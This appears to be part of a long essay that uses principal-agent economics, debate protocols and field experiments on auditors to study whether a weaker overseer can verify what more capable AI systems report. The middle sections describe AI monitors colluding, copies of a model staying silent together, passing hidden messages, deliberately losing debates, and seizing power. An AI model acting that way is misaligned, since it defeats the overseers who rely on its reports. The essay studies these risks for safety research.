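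She can get the same result at half the cost. She sets the expected loss at 5 for half of her monitors and at zero for the rest, and does not tell the manager which kind he faces. If he offers a token bribe, it works half the time, leaving him with 5, and fails half the time, leaving him with 5 − 10 = −5, so on average he gains nothing. A bribe of 5 would always work but would use up his whole gain. Using more levels of pay saves even more, and Ortner and Chassang find savings above 50% in plausible cases.

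The scheme breaks down if monitors can prove to the manager what they earn. If the manager is already unsure how strong a monitor's scruples are, adding more uncertainty can also raise the cost of deterring the manager, depending on how scruples vary across monitors.

Von Negenborn and Pollrich go further and randomise the whole contract. In their example, a company wants to open a branch in the right town, but the manager would gain 10 from the wrong one. The manager can mislead the company only if the supervisor joins in the lie. The company draws one of three contracts at random and tells only the supervisor which it is. Under the first, a joint lie raises the supervisor's pay by 11 and lowers the manager's by 22. Under the second, it lowers the supervisor's pay by 11 and raises the manager's by 22. Under the third, it changes neither person's pay.

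The supervisor most willing to lie is therefore the one whose lie would hurt the manager most. A small bribe persuades the supervisor under two of the contracts. The manager gains 10 under one and loses 12 under the other, and he pays the bribe in both cases. To persuade the supervisor under all three, he would have to offer at least 11, which is more than the 10 he would gain on average. So no bribe is worth offering, and since the payments average out to zero, the company learns the truth for free.

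Von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that contracts like this can eliminate the principal's losses from collusion in a broad class of models. They trace the losses in earlier work to contracts that collected reports from the two parties without telling either one something the other didn't know. To copy the scheme, an heir would need staff who accept large gains and losses by lottery. If she cannot make the monitor pay, a cruder version comes close to the same result. She would also have to design the scheme without help from the people it is meant to restrain.

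### Pardoning the first to confess

Competition authorities break up price-fixing cartels partly by promising leniency to the first member who confesses. The heir could make her staff the same offer. Suppose each of two colluders gains 4 by keeping quiet and suffers a penalty of 20 if the truth comes out. Without leniency, neither would confess, since confessing brings a certain penalty. If the first to confess goes free but gives up the 4, confessing is better when the chance of exposure exceeds one in five. That chance includes the risk that the other colluder confesses, so the offer works best on people who distrust each other. It has no effect if they trust each other and the heir rarely discovers anything herself.

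A colluder who has concealed wrongdoing for a long time has more to confess. *Cover-ups* (Bloch and Kranton 2019) models an executive who knows that a valuable employee has done something seriously wrong. In each period the executive either reports the employee or covers for them, and a new prosecutor decides whether the suspicion justifies an investigation. An investigation can fail even when the employee is guilty.

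Each successful cover-up makes the next one safer. Suppose a prosecutor thinks there is an even chance that the employee is guilty, and an investigation would expose a guilty employee half the time. If the investigation finds nothing, the prosecutor should lower the chance of guilt to one in three. Later prosecutors start from that lower suspicion and investigate less often, so the executive covers up more often. Public outrage about such crimes reduces cover-ups at first, but prosecutors then expect fewer cover-ups and investigate less.

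In this model, an executive who reports at the first opportunity faces no penalty, while one who reports later is penalized for the earlier cover-ups. Bloch and Kranton use this to explain why people keep hiding things even when they expect to lose in the end. Their example is Volkswagen, which in 2009 began selling diesel cars with software to cheat American emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University published suspicious road-test results in 2014, but the company did not admit the deception for more than a year. By then it had new cars waiting at American ports and faced penalties for years of concealment.

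If the heir pardons only prompt confessions, her finance chief can't confess without punishment once he has signed one false set of accounts. Pardoning old cover-ups would let him do so, but it would also make the first false signature less risky. Bloch and Kranton find that penalties for discovery can discourage cover-ups if they rise with each period of concealment. An employee's approaching retirement can also discourage them, because the executive then has less to gain from keeping him.

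### Silence without a bribe

Most of these remedies make a bribe more expensive or less reliable, but colluders may not need money. Tirole expected most hidden transfers inside organisations to take other forms. His paper cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their employees and told their superiors little.

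A monitor may want what the employee wants. If the auditor believes that the brake factory must meet its target to survive, and cares more about its survival than about the heir's reward of 8, the auditor will stay silent without the employee having to pay or even ask.

Repeated dealings can also replace payment. Suppose two managers inspect each other's factories in turn. An inspector who stays silent gives up a reward of 6 but spares the other manager a loss of 10. If each stays silent only as long as the other does, silence is worthwhile for both whenever the chance of another round is at least 60%. Tirole concluded that long relationships inside an organisation have a drawback, and that this helps explain why organisations use consulting firms and move civil servants between posts. The heir could rotate her auditors, though each new one would know less about brakes.

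Correlated agents can all stay silent even if they share no aims or history and never communicate. Economists usually study correlation in what agents know. For example, Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, find that when agents' private information is correlated, the principal must accept some inefficiency to keep them from colluding. Copies of one AI model raise a different problem because their choices are correlated too.

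This undermines the scheme with two monitors, which relies on each gaining by telling the truth when the other lies. If the monitors are copies that always choose alike, one never tells the truth while the other lies, so the heir never applies the reward or the penalty. Either both tell the truth and get nothing extra, or both lie and keep 5 each. A developer who trained the two copies on these payoffs would be rewarding them for lying.

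Large numbers of insiders also offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose 1,200 insiders know about a fraud and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99^1,200, or about 6 in a million. If they all choose alike, it is 99%. The average number of reports is 12 in both cases, but in the second there is a 1% chance of 1,200 reports and otherwise there are none. Between these extremes, the chance of silence depends on how many separate decisions the insiders make.

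| Separate decisions | Insiders sharing each decision | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 0.0006% |
| 120 | 10 | 30% |
| 12 | 100 | 89% |
| 1 | 1,200 | 99% |

Real copies fall somewhere in between, since they work from different instructions and documents and do not always act alike. Correlation also helps the principal. If a developer can stage a convincing fraud and see one copy report it, that is good evidence that the others would too, whereas one employee's honesty is weak evidence about other employees.

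### Would AI systems inform on one another?

Eric Drexler, an engineer and AI researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* that AI systems won't necessarily collude just because they are highly capable. Developers decide how the systems differ in training, knowledge and task, what they remember, and whether they can communicate. They can also assign some systems to find faults in others' work. A conspiracy to deceive people would then have to include every system able to expose it. In the table's terms, Drexler wants many separate decisions.

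Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect sufficiently capable systems to collude anyway. On the book's website, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares the arrangement to a city of sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children. The children keep a treasure chest and reward anyone who informs on a plot. This can work while the sociopaths are divided, but probably not once they can take the chest.

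Yudkowsky and Soares add that the systems would have unusually strong reasons to cooperate with each other if people used them to solve the alignment problem, because success would give people an AI on their side and systems with other aims would lose their last chance at power. A weak monitor may miss the tricks of the systems it watches, while a strong one may join them. Developers also can't count on keeping the systems apart, because even separately trained models can already pass each other hidden messages. Experiments have since measured how often AI monitors collude.

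The two sides disagree about whether people will still control the thing a potential informer wants. People will if enough systems are Sycophants, but not if most are Schemers, as Cotra's pessimists expect.

Drexler's proposal is strongest against correlated silence, where the colluders make the same choice without a plan. It also helps against deliberate plots, as long as one report is enough for developers to shut the plotters down. Similarly, in the treasure-chest comparison, the children's rewards can work until the sociopaths are strong enough to ignore them. Once AI systems are that strong, variety alone would not protect anyone, although systems with different aims would still have to trust each other to share what they took. The protection also depends on how different the systems are, and models from rival companies learn from much of the same text.

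An agent willing to inform still needs the heir to believe its report. In Tirole's 1986 model, the principal can believe a report because nobody can forge the proof. But an AI system that can write a convincing safety record can also write a convincing accusation, and the accused system can write an equally convincing defence.

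## Theory: can a weaker judge decide between competing arguments?

Suppose the head of production tells the heir to ship a new batch of brakes, and the head of safety tells her to scrap it. Each has written a long report that she cannot follow. She is now a judge, a weaker party who must decide between the arguments of people who know more. Because they disagree, she knows that at least one of them is mistaken or lying, a warning she would not have had if they had agreed. To work out which one, she needs something she can check, or two executives who actually gain by exposing each other.

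### Experts with opposite interests

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. As in Tirole's 1986 model, the parties can hide evidence but not forge it. Suppose a laboratory has scored the brakes from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, and the head of production has the report and wants to ship. The heir is shrewd, and if he shows her no report, she assumes the score is 1. He therefore shows her any score above 1. She learns the score even though her only source is a biased employee with no rival to correct him.

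This works only if she knows that the report exists and which way he leans. A more trusting heir might assume an average score of 5.5 when he says nothing. He shows her scores of 6 and above and hides the others, whose true average is 3. If the head of safety has the same report and wants to scrap the batch, the heir will see the low scores too. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for knowledge and shrewdness if the parties' interests are opposed enough, or if the judge is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings, the judge needs both competition and scepticism. If both executives have bonuses tied to shipments, neither shows a low score, so the trusting heir learns no more from two executives than from one.

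Before a judge can weigh evidence, somebody usually has to look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may look harder than one neutral investigator. Suppose the heir might expand the brake factory, shrink it or leave it alone. A search for reasons to expand costs the searcher 1 and succeeds half the time, and so does a separate search for reasons to shrink. The heir makes a change if she sees reasons only for that change, and leaves the factory alone if she sees reasons for both changes or neither. She can base a searcher's pay only on her final decision.

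No reward based on her decision can make it worthwhile for a single investigator to do both searches. If he does one, he changes her decision half the time. If he does both, he still changes it only half the time, because the reasons he finds sometimes cancel out. Suppose instead she hires two advocates and pays each 4 when she decides his way. If both search, each wins a quarter of the time and earns 1 on average, which just covers the cost of searching, while an advocate who doesn't search never wins.

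The advocates could do better by pooling their pay. If only one searches, that advocate wins half the time and earns 2 on average at a cost of 1. They split the profit, and the heir hears only one side. If they stay rivals, though, hiring them may save money. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends Dewatripont and Tirole's work to contracts that reward the information itself, finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

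Often the heir cannot check her experts' claims at all. Economists call such claims cheap talk. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that a judge can generally still learn everything two experts know if the question has more than one dimension, however much their interests conflict with hers. Suppose the heir must set one budget for testing and another for advertising. The head of safety wants the testing budget to be 10 higher than is best for the heir, but agrees with her about advertising. The head of sales wants the advertising budget to be 10 higher than is best for her, but agrees with her about testing. So she asks the head of safety about advertising and the head of sales about testing. Neither gains by lying, so she learns the best figure for each budget.

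If both experts wanted more testing, this scheme would give her an honest figure for advertising but not for testing. Two experts with different biases can also defeat the scheme if each lies in the other's favor. Suppose an expert's loss is the sum of the squared distances between the two budgets and the ones they want. When both are honest, each loses 10² = 100. If each overstates by 5 the budget the other wants raised, each loses 5² + 5² = 50, and the heir overspends on both.

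All three results therefore depend on what the experts want, which she cannot observe. An open quarrel between them is weak evidence of what they want, because two executives who both want the brakes shipped could still argue in front of her about whether to ship them this week or next.

### Questioning someone who knows more

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in which the expert has unlimited computing power. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing time questions a prover who may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

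Suppose an employee tells the heir that two brake pads are made of different materials, but they look identical to her. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks him whether she did. If he can tell them apart, he is always right. If the pads are identical, he can only guess, however intelligent he is, and his chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. So if he is right twenty times in a row, she has good reason to believe there is a difference, even though she still can't see it.

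Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier can check the answer to any problem in the class PSPACE by questioning a single prover. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The computation may still take exponentially long, so that its time could double with each symbol added to the question. Computer scientists write Shamir's result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs.

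With two provers who cannot communicate, the verifier can check even more. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990 that she can check claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long, too long for her to read. These claims form the class NEXP, and the result is written MIP = NEXP, where M stands for "multi-prover".

To see why separation helps, suppose the manager and the auditor claim to have a schedule that puts 1,000 machines on three shifts so that no two machines on the same power line share a shift. The heir questions the two agents in separate rooms, asking each for one machine's shift. If she asks both about the same machine, their answers must match. If she asks about two machines on the same power line, their answers must differ. Neither agent knows which machine she asked the other about. If no such schedule exists, any answers they prepare in advance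 will clash on some pair of questions. The clash may affect only one pair in thousands, so the full proof writes the schedule in a more redundant form that makes any lie produce clashes on many pairs.

If the two provers can talk during the questioning, they can always make their answers consistent. They then act as one prover, and the verifier can again check only problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much smaller than NEXP.

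Isolating the manager and the auditor from each other works even if they want exactly the same thing and rehearse beforehand, because the heir doesn't rely on their rivalry. It also works on correlated agents. Two copies of an AI model might give matching answers without talking, but that would not help them describe a schedule that doesn't exist.

But these methods need exact claims, and whether brakes are safe enough to sell is partly a matter of judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult human judgement as a black box, which gives answers but whose workings nobody has written down. The paper shows that competition between the provers can make up for this.

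### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had already proposed such a competition as a way to train AI systems. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system said the most useful true things. One system wins only if the other loses. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case each system does best by being honest.

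In one of their examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument, but if both debaters play well, its outcome is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play lets a judge settle every problem in PSPACE, if the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question. A judge listening to one system can confirm any answer that comes with evidence she can check. If a second system can reply, the first wins only if it can make a statement to which the second has no good answer. Each further exchange lets the judge settle harder questions. For example, two expert players could show her who wins from a given position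 in the board game Go by playing the game out, since even a novice can count the score.

Debate between systems with unlimited computing power covers the same precisely defined problems as questioning one prover, but it also works when the last step is a matter of human judgement. Suppose the head of production defends the brakes with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The head of safety says which half of the argument contains the error, then which half of those steps, and so on. After ten rounds one step remains, and the heir has to judge only that step.

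The judge may need to read very little to decide a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation of *s* simple steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which step it is and three more to check it. The total is about 13 bits for 1,000 steps and 23 for a million. They also proved that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits.

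Debate can also use isolation. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a form of cross-examination in which a debater can question a saved copy of its opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. For a language model, developers can get the same effect by deleting the later messages from its input. A debater that lies must then either settle every detail in advance, which gives its opponent a fixed story to attack, or risk contradicting itself. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the set of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP.

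All of this assumes that both debaters want to win. If the head of safety secretly wants the brakes shipped, he can lose on purpose by pointing to the wrong half in the first round. The score gives a Sycophant a reason to win, but a Schemer may not care about the score.

The theorem also requires a judge who gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They suggested using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly and avoiding those. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cautions against treating the PSPACE theorem as a guarantee about what human judges could supervise, and argues that research on the subject should focus on learning. Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true things the judge hears. Holland,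 Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can use this freedom to pursue other aims.

### An error that nobody can find

In the 1,000-step example, the head of safety knew where the error was. Suppose instead that he knows the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. If he guesses which half contains the error each time, he has about one chance in a thousand of being right ten times in a row. The heir could check 20 steps at random, but she would find the error only 2% of the time.

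| False steps among 1,000 | Chance that 20 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 950 |
| 10 | 18% | about 260 |
| 100 | 88% | about 30 |

Random checks protect the heir well if an argument can be wrong only when it contains many errors, but they are nearly useless if a single well-hidden error can make it wrong.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both debaters know contains an error, but neither can say where. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test proves it is not prime, so it has smaller prime factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest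 debater could not reliably say which one without being able to factor the number.

A judge might see through this example because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. But Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem in practice when they had people debate physics questions about icebergs and a ball on a string. They found a general method of obfuscation. The dishonest debater argues for a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then treats that claim as established and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, false claims soon build up, and the debater can use them to support almost anything without knowing which ones are false.

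No simple rule solves this problem for the judge. Honest debaters sometimes need long arguments too, and a dishonest opponent can always object that there must be an error somewhere. If the judge accepts this objection, no long argument can win, but if she rejects it, obfuscated arguments win. Checking individual steps carefully isn't enough either. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

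The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have realistic limits, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources. This shrinks the class of problems she can judge from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems whose solutions come with a proof short enough to write out and check.

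This is a serious restriction, because experts know many things they could not prove to a layperson step by step. An engineer may be rightly 90% sure that a brake design will fail, based on the hundreds of designs she has seen. AI systems may have the same difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a system's own reasoning can be short while a version people can judge is too long for the system to produce. If making an argument readable squares its length, 1,000 steps become a million.

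### Two replies and their assumptions

One reply is to make the debater write out the whole argument anyway. In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023), the first debater sets out every step in a form that a person could judge. The second debater challenges one step, and people judge only that one. Because each step is simple, an honest opponent can find the error among 1,000 steps by reading them all. This takes a realistic amount of computing, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

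The method assumes that the debaters can predict very accurately how people would judge any step. If people disagree, it also requires that small shifts in their judgements do not add up to a large shift in the conclusion. In one example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in one study. If its opponent disputes this estimate, human raters assess the study, and the model wins if close to 75% of them find the flaw.

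The number of ratings is fixed but large. The published formula requires millions of ratings of the disputed step, even if a shift of one percentage point in human judgement moves the conclusion by at most one point. The method also doesn't help with arguments too long to write out, where obfuscation does the most damage.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tackles those arguments by changing the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each part is to be true, not find the error. Alice must then pick a part and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. They divide that part in turn, and a person judges the last piece. Alice scores only when she is right about the direction of Bob's error.

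In a simplified version of the 1,000-step example, Bob says that one step is false but he doesn't know which, so each step has a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know either, so she cannot reliably pick a step where his estimate is wrong. His estimate that the conclusion fails therefore stands, and the obfuscated argument loses even though no one has found the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can always keep Alice from beating him in this way, on average, with not much more computing power than she has.

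But a dishonest Bob could say the same about an argument with no errors. An honest Alice could pick any step and truthfully reply that 99.9% is too low, but she would gain almost nothing because Bob is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point. The protocol therefore works only for conclusions that stay likely despite such small doubts about the steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number *ρ*. If the probability that each step is wrong is at most *ε*, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most *ρε*, however the errors are related.

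Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. To overturn the conclusion, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4. A doubt of 0.1% about each study then adds up to a doubt of at most 0.4% about the conclusion. For a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be right, *ρ* is 1,000, and a doubt of 0.1% about each step can add up to a doubt of 100% about the conclusion.

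An honest Alice can win only if she has a stable argument, one with a small *ρ*, and can answer every question it raises. If she has no such argument, the protocol has to reject her claim even when it is true, because it can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of parts Alice creates at each stage. The bound on his work includes a factor of 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

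These conditions are easy to get wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability through conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision corrects the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a better protocol, but for the same class of stable problems.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that if the honest opponent's work is computationally efficient, a debate can be turned into an argument by a single prover with the same guarantees. A judge who had a trustworthy program as capable as the opponent could run it herself instead. The heir has no such program, so she has to rely on a rival whose motives she cannot see.

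### Is verification impossible for a weaker principal?

A gap in ability doesn't by itself prevent a weaker principal from verifying what her agents tell her. Shamir's theorem holds even if the prover has unlimited intelligence, and the brake-pad test works equally well however clever the agent is. For exact claims of this kind, it doesn't matter whether the agents collude, because the heir can check the claims without an honest opponent.

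The heir cannot verify a claim if everything she can observe would look the same whether the claim is true or false. Suppose everyone who knows about the brakes wants to ship them, they can forge the test records, and she has no other source of information. She then gets the same reports whether the brakes are good or bad, so she cannot use the reports to tell which is true. An experienced engineer who saw only those reports would do no better. To find out, she needs evidence the staff cannot control, such as an outside laboratory's test of a brake she picked at random, or testimony from an informed employee who gains by telling her the truth.

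An obfuscated argument can be checked in principle, but checking it takes too much work. One of the 1,000 steps is false, and the judge might recognise the error if someone showed it to her, but nobody can find it in the time available. More computing power might solve the problem, as might a different argument for the same conclusion that doesn't depend on every step. Separating the debaters or setting them against each other doesn't help if neither knows where the error is.

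Verification can also fail at the last step. If ten rounds of debate end in a question about metal fatigue that the heir gets wrong half the time, her verdict is no more reliable than a coin toss. Experiments are needed to measure how often people and AI models get such questions right.

A weaker principal can rely on debate for a claim that rests on judgement if she can judge the smallest steps and someone who wants her to find the error can point to it. If nobody can point to it, she can still rely on random checks, provided the conclusion is false only when many steps are false. If she has none of these and no independent evidence, she cannot verify the claim.

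An heir who can't confirm that the brakes are safe can still refuse to sell them, much as prover-estimator debate rejects an unstable argument. This protects her from selling bad brakes, but she also loses the sale of good ones. Such losses could be large, since Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument short or robust enough to verify in this way.

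## Experiments with human auditors, officials and expert sellers

Economists have run field experiments in which a supervisor had evidence outside the control of better-informed agents. The most complete took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit by a private firm. The auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. Under the ordinary system, the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants said some reports sold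 for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

The rules already contained safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But an auditor who reported high pollution still risked losing the client.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010, and randomly put about half of them under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew how likely these back-checks were but not where they would happen. In the second year their pay also depended on how closely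 their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the colleges also back-checked plants that had stayed in it. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, but the true share was 59% according to the back-checks. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

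Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the change. The main problem was therefore hidden action rather than hidden type, which is encouraging for an heir who cannot tell an honest auditor from a dishonest one.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audit found their average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's habits, since honest reports changed the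 plants' conduct only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time when a reading was below one and a half times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when it was above ten times the limit.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so the results don't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But all the auditors under the new rules became eligible at once, so there was no comparison group for the bonus alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have worked without back-checks, because auditors could have pocketed the money or passed it back to the plants.

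The new rules left some gaps. Three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, so even an honest reading might have understated their usual pollution. Two years may have been too short for the colleges and the auditors to learn to collude, a risk that Duflo and colleagues name. Kofman and Lawarrée's model of random outside audits rules out this risk by assuming that the outsider is incorruptible.

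The regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's environment ministry issued national audit rules in August 2025. These will also assign auditors at random and bar those with financial or family ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national scheme also needs pooled fees and repeat audits. The Gujarat results support that advice, since random assignment does little good if the plant can still reward its auditor.

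### Village roads in Indonesia

The heir could ask the people who see the work every day instead of hiring outsiders. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared local witnesses with professional auditors in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. A village team bought the materials and hired the workers. It could steal by billing for stone that never arrived or for labour that villagers had given free.

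To estimate each road's actual cost, engineers dug ten holes in it and measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their pay. Some material is lost even in honest construction, so Olken had four short test roads built to measure the loss. Missing spending was the gap between the village's accounts and this independent estimate.

A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, some villages learned that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting. On average, 19.2% of road spending was missing in these villages, compared with 27.7% in the others. The difference is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, but it is significant when the estimate includes the drains and walls that went with the roads.

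J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* points out that many people considered the auditors' agency corrupt. Even so, villages that scored better on the auditors' administrative checklist had less money missing by the engineers' measure, which suggests that an imperfect monitor can still be useful.

Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors found fault with 90% of the villages, but mostly for problems such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders, which could not support a prosecution. The main threat was public embarrassment. Audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending there fell to about 6%.

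Some officials may also have switched to giving jobs to relatives, which the auditors did not check. Audits made relatives of the project's head 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, when the average household's chance was 30%. Olken leans towards nepotism as the explanation, though relatives might have been more reliable workers. Holmström and Milgrom's theory of multiple tasks predicts this kind of shift when a principal measures only part of what an agent does.

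To strengthen local monitoring, Olken's team sent hundreds of villagers written invitations to the meetings where the project team had to account for its spending. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend uninvited, and without these invitations village heads could fill the room with supporters. In some villages the invitation came with an anonymous comment form, and a member of Olken's team read out a summary of the replies. Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

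One reason is that most villagers had little to gain from speaking up. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but did not reduce the theft of materials, which made up most of the road's cost. A labourer who exposed stolen wages might get his own pay back, but one who exposed missing stone would make an enemy and share the benefit of a better road with some 2,500 other adults. Villagers do seem to have had some idea that materials were being stolen. In related work, Olken found that their suspicions tracked inflated prices for materials and had almost no connection with missing wages.

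Officials could also choose who commented. In some villages neighbourhood heads handed out the comment forms, and in others schoolchildren took them home. Forms sent through schools reduced missing spending by about 5 to 9 points, while those handed out by neighbourhood heads had no such effect and brought back more favourable comments. An heir who asks the brake manager to pick workers for her to interview should expect the same result.

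A later reanalysis, also titled *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2025), found village monitoring more effective than Olken had. However, its benefit shrank by more than 90% where a government audit was also certain. Gonzalez and colleagues' 2020 working paper reports the average missing spending in each group, combining invitations with and without comment forms.

| | No extra invitations | Invitations through schools |
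|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4% chance of audit | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Certain audit | 19.2% | 20.1% |

In villages that were not guaranteed an audit, invitations through schools did nearly as much good as a guaranteed audit. Combining the two achieved no more than the audit alone. Villagers who knew that auditors were coming attended fewer meetings and spoke less, perhaps because they thought their efforts would make no difference. The reanalysis divides Olken's villages into small groups to test an idea the experiment was not designed for, so it is weaker evidence than the main result on audits. Still, it suggests that an heir who announces a thorough outside inspection may hear less from her workers.

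### Experts who sell what they recommend

Unlike the auditors and road builders, many expert sellers do not have to account to anyone for their work. Economists call a service a credence good if its buyers may never learn whether they needed what they bought, as with repairs and medical treatment. Researchers can measure fraud in these markets by posing as customers whose true needs they already know.

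Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, did this with taxi rides in Athens. Drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the best route. Passengers who seemed not to know the local tariff were about 15 percentage points more likely to receive a manipulated bill. How rich the passenger looked made no difference. The drivers matched the fraud to what each passenger seemed unable to check, much as the employee in the hidden-action model gains by knowing which of his failures the heir will miss.

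In Switzerland, a young man whose only dental flaw was superficial and needed no treatment visited 180 dentists. *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) reports that 28% recommended treatment anyway. Dentists who could offer an early appointment, a sign of spare capacity, recommended treatment significantly more often. In ordinary visits, the patient received fewer unnecessary recommendations when he presented himself as having higher social status. Some dentists may have misjudged the tooth rather than lied, but there is no obvious reason why honest mistakes would be more common among dentists with spare capacity.

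Who pays the bill also affects how much experts charge. Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter (2016) took computers with a known fault to repair shops. The average bill was about €70, but more than 80% higher when the shop learned that an insurer would pay. Most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and inflated working hours. In a survey, repair shops attributed the higher bills to insured customers caring less about keeping costs down. Suppliers may assume the same about an heir who owns a trillion-dollar company.

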